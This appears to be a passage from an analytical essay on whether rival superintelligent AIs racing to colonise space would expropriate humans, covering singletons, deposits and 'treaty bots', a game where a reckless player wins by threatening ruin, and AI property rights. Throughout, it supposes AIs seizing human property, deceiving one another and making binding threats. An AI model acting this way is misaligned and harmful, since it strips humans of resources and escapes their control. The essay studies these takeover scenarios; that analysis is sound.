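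A world government could ban practices that help one side win but that almost nobody wants. Such a government is one form of singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of the world it governs. Bostrom notes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could solve coordination problems that many independent agencies might be unable to solve.

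A singleton would face almost no pressure to hurry, which would help humans bargain with it, but it would also have no rival that might punish it for breaking its word. Humans would then depend on what it wanted and on whatever they could still offer it.

Assadi's second condition doesn't require a central power. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licenses, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot over every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Rivals within the solar system might manage something similar, since they could watch each other's launches, but settlers who never meet again would find it much harder.

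A strong enough defense would let a group ignore its competitors. Before outsiders could sail to the Andaman Islands, for example, the hunter-gatherers there faced no pressure from farmers. But defense protects only what someone already holds. Hanson's model assumes that conquering a settled oasis isn't worth the trouble, yet its colonists still race for the empty ones. So Assadi's third condition may protect patient settlers once they have somewhere to live, without removing their reason to hurry there.

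Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower limit on the probability that competition will decide the future:

*P* ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defense).

The formula assumes that competition wins if all three conditions fail, and the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who gives each condition an even chance should put the probability that competition wins at 12.5% or more. Getting it below 1% takes about 80% confidence in each condition. The conditions could also be met too late for humans, who need at least one to hold during the race at home.

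### Making promises binding

Even rational rivals can fail to reach an agreement because neither can commit to keeping it later. In Assadi's example, two countries both think the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60–40 and avoid fighting, but the first country would then be stronger and might demand more. Two AIs dividing the solar system would have the same problem, especially if attack is stronger than defense at that stage.

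One solution is a deposit that a party loses if it cheats. Assadi discusses a proposal to secure environmental treaties this way, and suggests that it could work for peace treaties. A deposit could also, in theory, protect a bargain with humans. In the opening example, the AI gains 10 from expropriation and 0.5 a year from the bargain. If cheating also lost the AI a deposit worth 5, the patience threshold would rise from 5% to 10%. With a deposit of 9.5, it would reach 100%.

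An AI that doubles its machines every year would fall behind if it left most of its resources idle as a deposit. It might agree if every rival set aside the same share, since none would then gain on the others. Humans could not keep the deposit from a superintelligence, so another AI, or some machine that no single party controlled, would have to hold it.

Rivals might together build what Assadi calls "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without taking further orders from either side. But one builder could hide a flaw in the design. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for checking nuclear weapons before their destruction that would accept fakes but look legitimate to expert judges. The winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real weapon.

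Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this by showing each other their code. Assadi is skeptical, because an AI that resembles today's neural networks may understand its own workings little better than we understand our brains. Better technology might also help AIs deceive each other. Both are good reasons not to count on perfect agreements, but a delay treaty might only require rivals to check each other's launches and energy use, which they could do without understanding each other's code.

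### Who gains from a threat

In a 2026 discussion, Greenblatt thought a wasteful race for space was possible but pretty unlikely. He expected rivals to find it particularly easy to negotiate, because few of them would want expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith explains that an AI that wants to use galaxies, even just to make paperclips, will gladly agree that nobody should burn them, while a locust has no reason to agree because it wants to burn them.

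Wei Dai replied that even when negotiation is easy, it favors whoever can credibly threaten to destroy everything, or to risk doing so. To show this, he described a game that at most one player can win:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, but the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

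A's best move depends on what B would do. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. So B will press if it gets the chance.

A can predict this. If A passes, B presses, and A has a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 2, for an expected value of 1.2. If A presses the button itself, its expected value is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If A surrenders, it gets 2 for certain, so it surrenders.

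Nobody presses the button, so nothing is destroyed. The result is efficient by the usual standard, since no other outcome would make one player better off without harming the other. But B gets everything it wanted, even though A had the same button and the first chance to use it. A cannot copy B's strategy because A would rather let B win than risk ruin.

Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. In this game, if A could commit in advance to pressing the button unless B accepted a coin toss, B would accept, because it gets nothing if A presses. A's expected result would rise from 2 to 2.5, so rivals might race to be the first to commit.

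Greenblatt addresses whether rivals would waste the commons and Wei Dai addresses who would get it, so they are partly answering different questions and could both be right. Rivals might agree to slow down, which would remove the pressure to expropriate humans, while the most reckless of them still takes the largest share.

This is worrying if the AIs that care about humans are also the ones that most want to avoid ruin. But A gives way only because it values B's victory at more than 1.8. An AI that cares about humans might not value a rival's victory that highly unless the rival would spare them. A reckless AI could therefore gain by promising to spare humans, if it could make the promise binding.

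Destroying everything may also be harder than the game suggests. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least tens of millions of years and the energy from completely converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns. Greenblatt mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, as one way to destroy much more, but whether it is possible is still pure speculation. A threat to ruin one solar system is much more plausible and might be enough early in the race.

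### Rivals who protect humans

Rival AIs could also protect humans, though in the arguments covered so far they mostly make humans less safe. In Thompson's account, humans flee to gentler AIs, and in the race within the solar system, AIs might compete directly for human support.

Suppose two AIs are equally large and humans own industry a tenth as large as either AI's. In a proportional contest, the AI that wins humans over gets 52.4% of the prize and its rival gets 47.6%, so each AI has reason to make humans a good offer. But if the AIs double every year and human industry does not grow, after ten years human support adds only about 0.002 percentage points to an AI's share. Humans would have to use their influence early to get guarantees that last.

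Other AIs might also punish a promise-breaker because they fear the same treatment. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that giving AIs property would make them want to protect everyone's. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to let them seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would then wonder who was next. Unlike Thompson, he doesn't assume that human work would still be useful.

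This fear could restrain even a very impatient AI. The property it might lose later grows along with its industry, so the loss still matters despite its high discount rate. In the proportional contest with yearly doubling, an AI that accepts a month's delay to keep a promise loses 2.9% of its expected prize. It should still keep the promise if breaking it would raise its chance of later losing everything by 3 percentage points. If keeping the promise meant a full year's delay, the added risk would have to be about 33 points. In a winner-take-all contest, the threat may not work at all, because an AI that falls behind loses everything anyway.

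But punishing a promise-breaker also takes resources, and a racer that does it alone may fall behind the others. Rivals would be more likely to cut off trade than to fight, unless they already wanted an excuse to attack.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objected that AIs could take property from humans, who produced nothing, and still respect the property of any AI that did useful work. Assadi replied that AIs that are useful today may later become obsolete. If the weakest AIs expect better models to replace them, they should oppose a rule that lets the strong take from the useless.

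Filan then pointed out that this argument needs AIs to keep improving in ways that leave older ones behind. If owners can upgrade an old AI, it has less to fear. Assadi answered that they might then be able to upgrade humans too, and suggested that some AIs might want to retire on their savings. He didn't want to rest his argument on that.

The fear should be strongest during the early race, when new models quickly replace old ones. It would largely disappear in the mature age that Hanson describes, when technology has stopped improving. This timing is good for humans, who most need protection during the early race.

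### Agreements that leave humans out

Another page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, predicts that AIs will respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen may still not steal from people. AIs might also inspect each other's minds to check their honesty, or jointly build a new AI that both trust. Humans could do neither, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

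Assadi's argument therefore works only if AIs coordinate well enough to maintain a system of property, but not so well that they can do without one. How an AI treats humans is useful evidence to other AIs if they judge each other partly by past behavior, but almost useless if they can read each other's intentions directly. Tools that would let rivals slow down together could also let them safely divide what humans own.

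History gives some support to both sides. Assadi notes that conquerors often left much property alone. The British did not confiscate everything in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. When the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and other tribes, further tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously, and this made later wars worse. But those tribes were also potential victims, and the example doesn't show that other powerful states became less willing to deal with the United States.

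Tasmania is the more worrying case. European settlers there killed much of the native population in the 19th century and sent the survivors to a penal colony. There were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. Assadi concludes that AIs are more likely to seize human property if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI gradually join human institutions. That is a reason to give AIs a stake in the existing system early, though they could still take most of what humans own through heavy land taxes while keeping property law in place.

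AIs that could easily exclude humans would still gain little if they all did so. If two equal AIs both seize human property and each saves a month, each ends up with less than a billionth more than if both had left it alone. An AI that valued human survival at even a billionth of its prize would therefore want the agreement to include humans. Its rival might demand something in return, perhaps as much as the first AI values keeping humans alive, but both would still be better off than in a race.
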